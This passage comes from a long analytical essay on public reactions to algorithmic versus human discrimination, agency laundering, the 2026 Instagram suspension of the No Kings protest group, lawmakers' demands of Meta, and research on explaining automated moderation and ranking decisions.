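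Companies can also benefit from having used an algorithm when the harm has nothing to do with discrimination. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on harmful errors by brands. Consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. They saw the algorithm as having less agency, and so as less responsible for the harm. They were harsher when the algorithm seemed more humanlike. An honest mistake involves no prejudice whether a person or an algorithm makes it, so the lack of an apparent bad motive can't be the only thing that protects a company.

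### Other countries and an opposite result

Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees of Norwegian financial technology firms to imagine that the discrimination had happened at their own company. These employees were also less outraged by the algorithm (6.16 out of 7) than by the person (6.60). The gap was absent among those who said they knew least about AI and widest among those who said they knew most, who may have been thinking of biased training data, though the researchers didn't ask. The sample was small and mostly male, and participants rated their own knowledge, but the result doesn't support the idea that people are less outraged by algorithms because they don't understand AI.

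*Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports a similar difference across six experiments on discrimination by gender, age, ethnicity and education. People wanted to punish an algorithm less than a person, apparently because they thought it had less free will. When the researchers described an algorithm as having free will, the desire to punish it rose from 3.94 to 4.56, compared with 4.98 for a human. Participants also wanted to punish a humanlike algorithm more than a plain one, which seems at odds with the unchanged outrage in the AeonTech study. It is unclear what participants thought punishing an algorithm would involve.

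Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, used discrimination scenarios written for a Chinese setting. They reported that moral responses to AI were roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations weaker than responses to people, whether the discrimination was by education, age or gender. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, gave 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States invented news reports about discrimination against women. In both countries, participants recognised the discrimination whether it came from AI or a person, but they saw AI as less of a threat to women than human discriminators.

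Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the reverse in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict isn't simply between rival laboratories. His explanation of the deficit starts with perceived prejudice, and by the same reasoning, people who see more prejudice in an algorithm should be more outraged by it.

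Surdel and colleagues presented the result as a conference poster, and no full paper or independent replication seems to have followed. Without the scenarios or the size of the difference, we can only narrow down the explanations. A change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the result, because the poster appeared a few weeks before Bigman and colleagues' paper, and people still reacted less strongly to AI in the 2026 experiments.

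Participants' assumptions about who made the algorithm could explain some of the reversal. CompNet's prejudice score varied from 3.79 to 5.05 depending on its makers, so a scenario that reminded participants of a male-dominated industry would raise the score. But openly sexist makers only raised CompNet's score to Mr. Davie's level. For a reversal, the human would probably also have to seem less prejudiced. A woman who rejects another woman might seem less prejudiced, and so might a man who makes a single doubtful decision, since he could have had another reason for it. An algorithm applies its rule to everybody, so even one sexist result suggests there will be more.

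The word "sexist" could also matter, because people call an advertisement or a dress code sexist for what it does, without imagining that it dislikes anyone. Bigman and colleagues averaged "is sexist" with items such as "dislikes women", which fit an algorithm less well. An algorithm would score higher on a questionnaire with more items like "is sexist". A single experiment could test these explanations by varying the human's gender, the number of decisions and the wording. The deficit has much more published evidence behind it so far, but the poster is a reason not to treat the deficit as a fixed feature of how people see machines.

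### How the affected groups respond

Most participants in these experiments judged events that happened to strangers, and people in the affected group may react differently. In Bigman and colleagues' large British sample, men were clearly less outraged at gender discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. The difference among women was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, were less likely to see unequal results as biased when they came from an algorithm. Participants believed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone, regardless of who they are. If the procedure seems fair, people can easily conclude that the rejected group must have been less qualified, and participants did become more willing to endorse stereotypes. Hu,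 Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, report that these participants were also less willing to act, for instance by signing a petition against the system.

Other studies haven't found these further effects. Bigman and colleagues asked participants whether men are statistically better than women at mathematics, and agreement was about 20 out of 100 both when a person had discriminated and when an algorithm had. Akay and colleagues found no difference between human and AI discrimination in people's willingness to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. But reading about human discrimination didn't make people any more willing than reading about an unrelated subject, so the study was a poor test of whether discrimination by AI makes them less willing.

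The explanation for an algorithm's bias also affects how the people it harms see the company. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) tested three explanations on women and African Americans. The algorithm had either treated the participants' own group badly or, for comparison, favoured it. The table shows the results for bad treatment, on seven-point scales where higher numbers are better for the company.

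| Who took part, and the case | Explanation tested | With that explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans, face recognition at a hospital chain | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans, car insurance prices | Proxies, such as a postcode standing in for race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women, courses offered by a university | Factual statistics about the group's past | 4.66 | 4.11 |

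Unrepresentative data and proxies made people think less of the organisation, while statistics made them think better of it. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that the first two look like a human sorting people by stereotype, whereas statistics look objective. We can't compare the sizes of the effects because each experiment used a different case. None of the experiments included a human discriminator, so they don't show whether these groups have an outrage deficit of their own.

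The distinction people are making is also thin. A postcode can raise someone's insurance price only because past claims from that area were higher, which is itself a statistic. In each case, somebody decided which information the algorithm would use. Overlooking that decision, and excusing the university because its figures were accurate, is under-attribution. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti worry that this muted response could make discrimination seem legitimate.

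### Agency laundering

An operator can take advantage of such reactions. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. Someone launders their agency when they hand a task to a technology or process and let its involvement obscure the responsibility they still have for bad results, which keeps others from demanding an account. Their examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions and the evaluation of schoolteachers by algorithm.

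Suppose AeonTech's executives train the algorithm on ten years of hiring records, from a period when the company hired few women, and put it into use without checking how it rates women. When the audit comes out, they say that the system taught itself and that nobody programmed it to prefer men. Even if this is true, the executives chose the records and skipped the check. Their statement draws attention away from those decisions and toward the algorithm, which has no motive and can't answer questions.

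Feed operators can do the same by telling an author who has lost her audience that the algorithm ranks posts by predicted interest. If she accepts that nobody meant to hide her post, she may not ask who set the weights.

A company can use an algorithm that causes harm without laundering its agency. If it publishes the algorithm's error rates and names a manager who answers for them, it has automated the decision without using the software to avoid responsibility. But laundering doesn't take an elaborate scheme. A company only has to let people go on believing that the software is responsible.

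This protection seems fairly fragile. It disappeared when people learned that CompNet's makers were sexist, and revealing a deliberate choice may also weaken it, even without any sign of prejudice. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) told participants about organisations choosing between two algorithms for hiring or dismissing staff, one accurate but gender-biased and the other fair but less accurate. The choice affected participants' moral emotions towards the organisation, which in turn affected whether they would speak well or badly of it. Their approval of the fairer algorithm depended on how much accuracy it gave up, so they were weighing the organisation's reasons as well as reacting to the word "biased".

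Describing that choice seems a better remedy than making people angrier at the software. Hu and colleagues strengthened moral responses to unethical AI decisions by making the AI seem more humanlike and by raising people's expectations of it. Either change might help people take the harm seriously. But the public might then blame the program instead of the people who deployed it, and the operator would have little reason to object.

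### When less outrage is fair

There is a good case for being less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Most of us think it is worse to reject someone out of contempt than by mistake, and criminal law often treats intentional harm more severely than careless harm. If nobody at AeonTech wanted to keep women out, a person who is less angry about the algorithm may have judged the situation correctly. Bigman and colleagues don't claim that the deficit is irrational, and they point out that algorithms may discriminate less than people do and that their biases are easier to correct.

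The experiments can't show which group of participants was mistaken, because the stories never state the true motive. The HR specialist might have disliked women, or might have copied earlier managers' ratings without thinking, as the algorithm might have. Participants gave the specialist prejudice scores of about 70 out of 100 without being told anything about the specialist's views. Part of the deficit could therefore arise because participants attributed too much prejudice to the person and judged the algorithm more accurately.

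But an employer can deserve blame without a bad motive, since the Path Model of Blame also covers harm that someone could and should have prevented. A company that screens thousands of applicants can compare the algorithm's ratings of men and women before it rejects anybody. Failing to check may deserve less anger than deliberate sexism, but it still deserves some blame. The company should be blamed more if it sees a gap and keeps using the algorithm.

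The Norwegian employees may have been making this kind of distinction. They were less outraged by the algorithm, but the study found no significant difference in how worried they were or how strongly they wanted an apology, an internal audit and an effort to hire more women. With only 155 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, someone can think nobody meant harm and want the company to answer for it anyway.

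### From hiring to feeds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that people read online for a small payment. Rating one's outrage on a slider takes much less effort than making a complaint. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also examined real complaints, using a US government database of problems with financial companies. Among 2,244 complaints from older Americans that mentioned algorithms, software, computers or automation, the 264 with words such as "bias" or "unfair" had a more negative tone than the rest, but this proves little because those words are themselves negative.

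Bigman and colleagues drew their participants from the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. The Turkish and Chinese studies suggest that the deficit isn't limited to Western countries, but researchers haven't tested for it in much of the world, including many of the countries where most of these platforms' users live.

The results are harder to apply to feeds. AeonTech's audit established that discrimination had occurred, whom it had affected and which stage had caused it. The woman whose photograph reached eleven people has no such information about her own case. She is also judging harm to herself, while most participants judged harm to others. And the experiments compare an algorithm with a person doing the same job, but nobody would expect a person to assemble her feed by hand each time she opens the app.

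Moderation is a closer match, because both people and software remove posts. If the hiring results carry over, telling a user that a classifier removed her post should make her less angry than telling her that a moderator did. It might also make her less likely to ask who set the threshold, though none of these experiments tested that.

Many users also already believe that a platform's owners have a commercial or political motive, so they are in much the same position as the participants who knew that CompNet's makers were sexist. The reaction to TikTok's failures in January 2026 fits this comparison. Software had blocked the messages and videos, but creators who distrusted the new owners were outraged at the owners.

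## What the public asks for when it suspects a motive

When people are angry with a platform, what they ask for depends partly on what they think went wrong. If they think someone gave an order, they want to know who gave it and whom the company had been talking to, and they may want those people punished. If they think the software made a mistake, they are more likely to ask for its logs and error rates, a quick appeal and a human reviewer.

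A remedy for the wrong cause may achieve nothing. Firing an executive won't fix a classifier that mistakes protesters for bots, so people who wrongly suspect a motive could demand changes that leave the fault in place. Faster appeals also won't stop an executive who is suppressing his critics' posts, because he can suppress their appeals too.

In January 2026, suspicion of TikTok's new owners led Democratic lawmakers to renew their calls for regulation within days, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously*. When Instagram suspended a protest group's account nine months later, critics made both kinds of demand at once.

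### Four hours on 17 October

The No Kings Coalition has organised several mass protests against President Trump since his inauguration. On Saturday 17 October 2026, 17 days before the midterm elections, it held nearly 3,000 events to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 pm Eastern time, during the events, its Instagram page disappeared and its administrators were locked out.

According to the No Kings Coalition's (2026) open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Instagram's owner, Meta, the company then didn't respond for about 90 minutes. At 3:03 pm, the coalition wrote, Meta made the page visible again and admitted in an email that it had been wrong to take the account offline, but the administrators couldn't get back in until 5:41. Shortly after five, before administrators regained access, Raw Story's *Fury as Meta accused of kneecapping nationwide No Kings rallies* (2026)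 was already quoting the organisers' demand for answers.

*Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Business Standard, describes the two explanations Meta has given through its vice president of communications, Andy Stone. On Saturday, Stone said that unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting had set off the company's automated systems, and that the suspension was clearly an error. Organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of updates and some livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*.

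On Sunday, Stone apologised again and said the trigger was reading, not posting. Instagram's engineers had found that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was opening profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate. This looked like bot activity to the security system. Stone didn't say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or what it was doing in connection with the account.

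Meta's change of explanation is only weak evidence of a cover-up, because engineers often guess wrong before they have read the logs, but a suspicious person will still see a company changing its story. The organisers did have good reason to reject the explanation about posting. Meta replaced it within a day with one about reading, which nobody outside the company seems to have been able to check.

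If Stone's second account is right, the security system correctly detected that a program was doing the reading. The mistake was taking down a well-known organisation's page during its biggest event of the autumn. That was partly a human choice, because people at Meta had decided to let the system suspend such an account before anyone looked at it.

Meta and the coalition also disagree about why the page came back. Stone said an automated review had restored it after about an hour, whereas the coalition wrote that Meta acted "only after intense public backlash". If the review works by itself, a group with fewer supporters would get its page back too, but if Meta acts only after a backlash, that group might wait for weeks.

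### Eight questions for Meta

In its letter, the coalition asked Meta to publicly answer eight questions by 21 October. The third column below gives the cause that each question fits best.

| | What the coalition asked | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which actions broke which policies, and will Meta release its enforcement logs? | Error |
| 2 | What contact has Meta had with the Trump administration about the protests, and did any government, party, advertiser or other organisation contact it about the account? | Motive |
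| 3 | Has Meta discussed voter mobilisation or the midterms with the administration? | Motive |
| 4 | Does Meta have internal directives about protests or about content critical of Trump? | Motive |
| 5 | Why did the #NoKings hashtag stop filling with posts on Instagram's desktop site that afternoon, and did Meta restrict other No Kings content? | Either |
| 6 | How far are AI agents involved in building, monitoring or running the automated systems? | Error |
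| 7 | Will Meta guarantee human review of automated midterm-related moderation within an hour, and provide emergency help? | Error |
| 8 | How do the systems that protect high-profile accounts from automated removal treat Trump and his allies, and how do they treat No Kings? | Either |

Three of the coalition's questions fit a motive, three fit an error and two could fit either. Some of these labels are debatable, since enforcement logs, for example, might show that an employee had ordered the suspension. But the coalition plainly asked about more than its suspicions. Its letter was also milder than its publicity. The press release headline in Common Dreams' *No Kings Coalition Issues Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg Demanding Answers* (2026) calls the suspension censorship, a word the letter never uses.

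Question 5 is valuable because it concerns an effect that didn't depend on the coalition's own account. A Claude tool reading too fast wouldn't obviously stop a hashtag from showing other people's posts. The hashtag might have failed for an unrelated reason, and comparing it with a non-political hashtag at the same hour would help show whether it had.

The coalition doesn't ask in its letter how many other accounts the same system wrongly suspended that day. If the system had also suspended the accounts of hundreds of bakers and football clubs for reading too fast, a political motive would look much less likely. If nearly all of the suspended accounts belonged to protest groups, the coalition would have a stronger case than the one in its letter.

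Only question 7 asks Meta to change how it reviews suspensions, and the change could be expensive. Suppose its software takes 24,000 actions a day on posts and accounts connected with the midterms, and each action needs five minutes of human review. That would be 2,000 hours of work a day, enough for 250 people on eight-hour shifts. Meta would need more people at busy times if every case had to be finished within an hour. These numbers are invented, but Meta could supply the real ones, and the argument would then be about how many reviewers it should pay for to keep the election fair.

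### What officials asked for

Five Democratic senators wrote to Zuckerberg on 22 October. IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) reports that they asked whether a human or an automated process made the decision, requested records of any discussions with the administration about the protests, and challenged the changes in Meta's explanation. Like the coalition, they made both kinds of demand. They offered no evidence in the letter that the administration was involved.

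Two House Democrats, Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin, went further in a letter that the Mastodon user JamesWNeal (2026) quotes via the news site MS NOW. They concede that technical glitches happen but add that Meta's are frequent and seem to "disproportionately impact the political opponents of President Trump". Figures on whom the errors affect could support or refute this claim, but a list of examples can't.

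Suppose each side has 2,000 political accounts and Meta wrongly suspends one in 200 of them during a campaign, regardless of party. Each side will lose ten accounts, hear mostly about its own ten, and have enough examples to write an angry complaint. One of the petitions on Resistbot's *Investigate Meta's Suppression of Democratic Voices Before the Midterms* infers a pattern from three cases, all on the petitioner's side of politics: No Kings, the supporters of President Lula in Brazil, and a Florida Senate candidate whose page reportedly vanished during a rally.

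Garcia and Raskin could also be right about the effect even if there was no motive behind it, as with Twitter's unequal suspensions in 2020. The party out of power may organise more protests, which cause the sudden bursts of activity that bot detectors look for.

A coalition of 14 attorneys general, led by William Tong of Connecticut, treated the suspension as an error. According to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity*, they asked when Meta had learned of it, what role human reviewers had played, which other legitimate election-related accounts had gone down and how users could get a wrongful suspension reversed. Tong said that Meta should be able to handle "a legitimate surge in online traffic". That criticism fits Stone's first explanation better than his second, which was that the traffic came from a single tool. People who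 assume an error can therefore also misidentify the cause.

The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, also called the suspension an enforcement error. It asked why Meta hadn't put No Kings in its cross-check programme, under which a person reviews decisions before Meta acts against certain important accounts. It also criticised Meta for publishing totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measures of how well its enforcement works. It cited Meta's action under its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts as a similar breakdown, and didn't allege a motive in either case.

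Both the senators and the attorneys general wanted replies by 29 October. Meta doesn't seem to have published an answer to either letter, or to the coalition's eight questions. Stone's two statements are still its public account.

Other groups looked beyond Meta for answers. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked the government for records that might show whether the administration was involved (CREW (2026)). The request makes sense for anyone who suspects an order from the White House, because a conversation between a company and a government can leave records with both. If the search found nothing, though, a determined sceptic could still argue that the two had spoken by phone.

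On the evening of the suspension, No Kings (2026) made a different suggestion to the coalition's own supporters, urging them to follow it on platforms that Meta doesn't own. Moving elsewhere protects a group from both a biased owner and an error-prone bot detector, so it works even if the group is wrong about the cause. However, the group loses any followers who don't move with it.

### The same suspicion on the right

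Conservatives made very similar complaints years before the No Kings case, though the supposed motive was different. Under President Biden, Instagram disabled the account of the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump, after it posted graphics about Hunter Biden. The group's leader, Brooke Rollins, accused Meta of silencing people it disagreed with, and Instagram restored the account after an outcry from conservatives, according to The Daily Signal.

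Meta's systems may make mistakes with politically active accounts of every kind, which would explain both cases. Or Meta may try to please whoever is in power, which would also produce victims on both sides. We can't tell from two anecdotes which explanation is right. The accusation was simpler in 2018, when Twitter's search bar stopped suggesting several prominent Republicans. Critics said Twitter was shadowbanning conservatives because it disliked their politics. Trump called this an illegal practice and promised to look into it. Congressman Matt Gaetz complained to the Federal Election Commission that Twitter might have made an illegal contribution to his opponents.

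These demands would have done little to fix a faulty search bar, but the pressure did produce some information. That September, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told a House committee that the fault had affected about 600,000 accounts. He also said the company had compared tweets by Democrats and Republicans in Congress and found no significant difference in how often people saw them. Twitter had done the analysis itself, so a sceptic could doubt it. But it was the kind of comparison needed to test the accusation, and Twitter would have had little reason to make it public if nobody had accused it of bias.

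Two states then passed laws in response to this suspicion. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed his state's law in May 2021 and said it would hold companies accountable if they discriminated in favour of "the dominant Silicon Valley ideology". It prohibited platforms from wilfully banning candidates for office and set fines of $250,000 a day for banning a candidate in a statewide race. Texas followed in September with a law that barred the largest platforms from removing posts or reducing their reach because of the viewpoint they expressed. Its governor, Greg Abbott, said social media companies were trying to silence conservatives.

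The main prohibitions in both laws depend on the reason for a restriction. In Florida, a candidate would have to show that a ban was wilful, and in Texas, a user would have to show that a post lost its audience because of its viewpoint. If Stone's account is correct, neither prohibition would have helped a group like No Kings, because a bot detector that counts page views does not measure viewpoint. Both laws therefore required users to prove motive, which outsiders can hardly ever confirm.

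Both laws also contained remedies for error, which attracted less attention. Texas required platforms to report regularly on how many posts they removed and to let users appeal removals. Platforms had 14 days, excluding weekends, to decide an appeal, so a user whose post about early voting was removed on 17 October 2026 could still have been waiting on election day.

In 2022 one federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's limits on how platforms moderate content, because they were probably unconstitutional, but let most of the state's disclosure rules stand. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and told the lower courts to examine the laws more thoroughly. But the majority wrote that a state may not change a platform's main feed to achieve the political balance the state prefers.

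In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then under Republican leadership, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship", a name that implied a motive. It invited comments from people who believed that platforms had banned them, shadowbanned them or cut off their income because of what they said or whom they associated with. The FTC also raised the possibility that companies had colluded, which would be a matter for competition law. But it also complained about confusing procedures and decisions that users couldn't appeal, which are problems whether or not anyone is biased.

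The inquiry was a weak way to find out whether platforms discriminate, because public complaints can't show how often platforms make mistakes or whether conservatives suffer more of them.

### Whether a perceived motive changes what people want

All of these demands come from politicians, campaigners and petitioners, who may not want the same things as the public. Researchers know a fair amount about how a perceived motive affects anger, but they have very little direct evidence on whether it changes support for regulation. No one seems to have published an experiment in which participants were told about the same moderation decision, with only the reason for it varied, and then asked which remedies they wanted.

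Research on related questions is mixed. The Norwegian employees who were less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person showed no clear difference in the remedies they wanted. Commenters on Xiaohongshu, however, tended to propose different responses depending on whom or what they blamed.

In a 2018 national survey, the Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that platforms intentionally censor political views, but less likely to want more regulation of technology companies. Many Republicans dislike regulation in general, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of suspicion. It does mean that people can be convinced platforms have a motive without wanting more regulation.

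In a good experiment, all participants would read about the same suspended account. One group would read that a bot detector had suspended it by mistake, another that an executive had ordered the suspension, and a third would get no explanation. Participants would then divide 100 points among remedies such as publishing error rates, adding human reviewers, releasing records of government contacts and fining the company. Because they couldn't fully support every remedy, their choices would show whether believing in a motive reduces support for the remedies for error.

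### The case against asking about motives

Questions about motive take up limited attention. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a journalist may get to ask a company only one question. In the No Kings letter, three of the eight questions were about motives that Meta would be unlikely to admit, and its critics would not believe a denial. Florida and Texas spent years defending prohibitions that depended on why a restriction was imposed, while a modest law about appeals and error rates might have faced less resistance.

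A mistaken accusation can also help the operator. If critics ask whether the White House ordered the suspension and it didn't, Meta can truthfully say no. That answer doesn't explain why its software could take down a major political group's page before anyone had looked at it, and readers who followed only the accusation may think the matter is settled.

Suspicion tends to divide people who might otherwise demand the same fix. No Kings and the America First Policy Institute would both benefit from a rule requiring a person to review the suspension of a large political account within an hour, but they seem unlikely to campaign for it together while each believes that Meta favors the other side. Tech.co's *Instagram Insists That Hiding Liberal Terms Was ‘Technical Issue’* describes an earlier case in which Instagram hid search results for "Democrats". Meta said that the fault also affected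 some Republican hashtags, which would mean that both parties had the same complaint.

Public pressure can also push the operator too far in one direction. Two months before the suspension, *Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) criticised Meta for weakening its election safeguards. One of its examples was a fake conservative influencer, created with AI, whose account attracted millions of views before Instagram removed it. Meta could catch such accounts sooner by making its detectors more sensitive, but it would then suspend more real people. Critics who talk about error rates have to say how many wrongful suspensions they would accept in exchange for fewer fakes, a question they can easily avoid by accusing the company of bad faith.

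### The case for asking anyway

Complaints about errors are boring, so companies can ignore them for a long time. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported in June that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts. Few people can have noticed that report, which came four months before the No Kings suspension. In October, Meta gave two explanations and two apologies in about a day, before it had received the coalition's letter. The angry public accusation was probably a large part of the reason, although a suspension this prominent might have drawn an apology anyway.

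People who ask only about errors will also miss a motive when there is one. In the spring of 2026, Meta confirmed that it had removed advertisements by lawyers seeking clients to sue social media companies over addiction (Rozen, 2026, *Meta faces US lawmaker scrutiny over removal of lawyer ads*). Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg that the advertisements broke none of Meta's standards and that the company was trying to "dodge additional accountability" (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Klobuchar Sound the Alarm on Meta Removing Ads*). The senators may be wrong about the reason, but someone at Meta decided to remove the advertisements, so better logs and faster appeals wouldn't have helped the lawyers.

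Questions about contact with a government are also reasonable. After years of Republican accusations, Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to censor posts about covid in 2021, according to a news article reproduced on techyes.pages.dev. The letter doesn't prove that Meta removed any particular post because of this pressure, but people who had asked only about classifier thresholds would never have learned that the pressure existed.

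The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they could do. If Meta spends a week searching its records for contacts that never happened, it loses some staff time. But if a government did get a company to silence its opponents during an election and nobody asked about it, the harm could be enormous and hard to undo. So even someone who thinks such an order very unlikely could want the question on the list.

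The second argument is the stronger reason to ask about motives at all, but it doesn't justify putting them first or building a law around them. Suspicion seems effective at getting a company to say something, but much less effective at getting it to say anything outsiders can check. Stone's statements, for example, came quickly and were fairly detailed, but didn't say who was running the tool.

The most useful demands are for information that people on both sides of the argument would find meaningful. In the No Kings case, the public could ask for a timed record of each step from the suspension to the restoration, showing where a person intervened. It could also ask how many other accounts the same rule suspended that day, and roughly what kind they were. A list of the political groups in the cross-check programme would help too. This information would support Meta's account better than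 another apology if that account is true, and would make an order much harder to hide if somebody gave one.

The Board has since had another chance to ask about procedure. On 2 December it announced a case about how Meta disables accounts (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Politicians are unlikely to write letters supporting it, but what the Board learns about how Meta disables accounts could also matter to the next protest group.

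## What explanations of automated decisions change

After Instagram suspended the No Kings account, nearly everyone who wrote to Meta asked it to explain what had happened. Platforms routinely explain smaller decisions, with a notice about a broken rule or a line on why a video appeared. Researchers have measured how such explanations affect people's understanding, their sense of fairness and what they post next. They have rarely asked whether explanations change people's beliefs about motive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

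### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the platform wrote to the woman whose photograph reached eleven people. It could offer her any of these:

| What it explains | Example | How it could correct a belief about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule she broke | "Your photograph broke our rule on nudity" | Points to a general policy instead of a grudge, if the company applies the rule to everyone |
| Which factors moved the score | "Our model predicted few replies" | Gives an ordinary cause, if the list of factors is complete |
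| What would have changed the result | "A higher chance of a reply would have put it in strangers' feeds" | Tests a particular suspicion, if the company varies the right thing |
| What the system is for | "We rank posts to keep people on the app" | Addresses the motive directly, if she believes the company |

Only a statement of purpose is about motive, but the other explanations can still weaken her suspicion by giving her another way to account for the eleven views.

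Naming a rule doesn't prove that the post broke it. *The Gray Area* (2026) analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers do much of the moderating. Moderators disagreed about one case in seven, and almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. Many disputes were about trolling and similar offences, where moderators have to guess what the user intended.

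The company could explain how a post got its score, or it could give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the ranker multiplies the chance of a reply by 5, of a repost by 1 and of a like by 0.5, and shows strangers any post that scores at least 0.10. The photograph has a 0.4% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 6% of a like, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.06. The company could explain that replies added only 0.02, or that a 1.2% chance of a reply would have raised the score to 0.10.

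Neither explanation shows whether the platform was hiding her because of her politics. To test that, the company could score the photograph again as if a similar user with different politics had posted it. If the score stayed at 0.06, her politics made no difference to the ranking. If it rose to 0.10, she would have evidence of unequal treatment, though not of the reason for it. This kind of explanation is probably the best for correcting a false belief about who is being targeted, but somebody she trusts would have to run the test.

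Platforms seldom explain automated decisions in ways that users can easily check. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, recorded 210 labels, menus and notices about ranking, advertising or moderation in the mobile apps of six large platforms. They judged that 82% helped users understand something, but only 14% led to a history, log or public record that users could check, and 5% gave a way to contest a decision. For recommendations, 7% led to such a record and 2% gave a way to contest a decision.

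Statements of purpose can be too vague to test. When TikTok launched a tool that explains recommendations, it described its goal as "to serve a range of relevant and entertaining content" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*). That description may well be true, but it leaves out advertising, and nobody could show that TikTok had failed to meet that goal.

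### What people learn about a feed

The clearest example of an explanation correcting a belief about motive comes from a study in which researchers used a tool to show Facebook users the posts that the News Feed had left out. Many users had noticed that some friends' posts were missing and assumed those friends had decided to exclude them. The tool showed that the friends had posted as usual and the software had filtered out the posts. Two to six months later, most participants were about as satisfied with the feed as they had been before they knew about the algorithm, but they felt more in control and used Facebook more actively.

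These users had attributed too much intent to their friends. The tool corrected that by showing them what the software did, without explaining what Facebook wanted. It could also have made them suspicious of Facebook, since a user who stops blaming her friends may start to wonder why the company hid their posts.

In the interviews reported in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, participants who used an interface with "seams" (visible hints about what the automated system was doing) quickly developed theories about the feed and made plans based on them. But theories formed quickly may be wrong, so hints like these could give people more theories but not more accurate ones.

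*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) compared different explanations of the News Feed in an online experiment. According to reading notes on the personal site jzhao.xyz, one type, the "how" explanation, covers the system's data and reasoning, and another, the "why" explanation, gives the motivations behind the system but doesn't reveal how it works.

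All of the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed worked, and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They did less to help participants judge whether the feed's output was correct, or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently. A user who can't make those judgments may easily mistake an error for a deliberate policy.

An honest explanation of a biased feed ought to make people more suspicious, so helping them judge bias is different from reassuring them. In an experiment with more than 160 online workers, some styles of explanation made an automated system seem less fair and others increased confidence in it. Participants' reactions depended partly on their existing views on algorithmic fairness.

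People can also learn from an explanation without noticing. In another experiment, showing participants the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm improved their tested understanding of it but didn't make them feel they understood it better. An operator that chose its explanations by asking users which ones felt helpful might therefore drop the ones that taught them most.

Stating a system's purpose can create suspicion where there was none. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 American students about recommender systems that also try to be fair to the people they recommend. Their example was the lending site Kiva, which could use such a system to promote borrowers whom lenders tend to overlook. Very few of the students had thought about this kind of fairness before the interviews. Most wanted organisations to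 state such goals openly, but one called the adjusted recommendations "manipulative in some sort of way". That student had assumed that recommendations reflect only the user's own tastes. Learning that somebody else's aims were involved gave the student a more accurate picture of the system, but also made them more suspicious.

### Removal notices on Reddit

Reddit moderators often explain removals in public comments, which makes the site unusually convenient for studying them. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) uses a sample of 32 million posts to compare what users did after a removal with and without an explanation. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

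The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so communities that explain removals may also differ in other ways, such as having clearer rules. Removal can also change behaviour by itself. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes University of Florida research in which users broke fewer rules after moderators removed a post.

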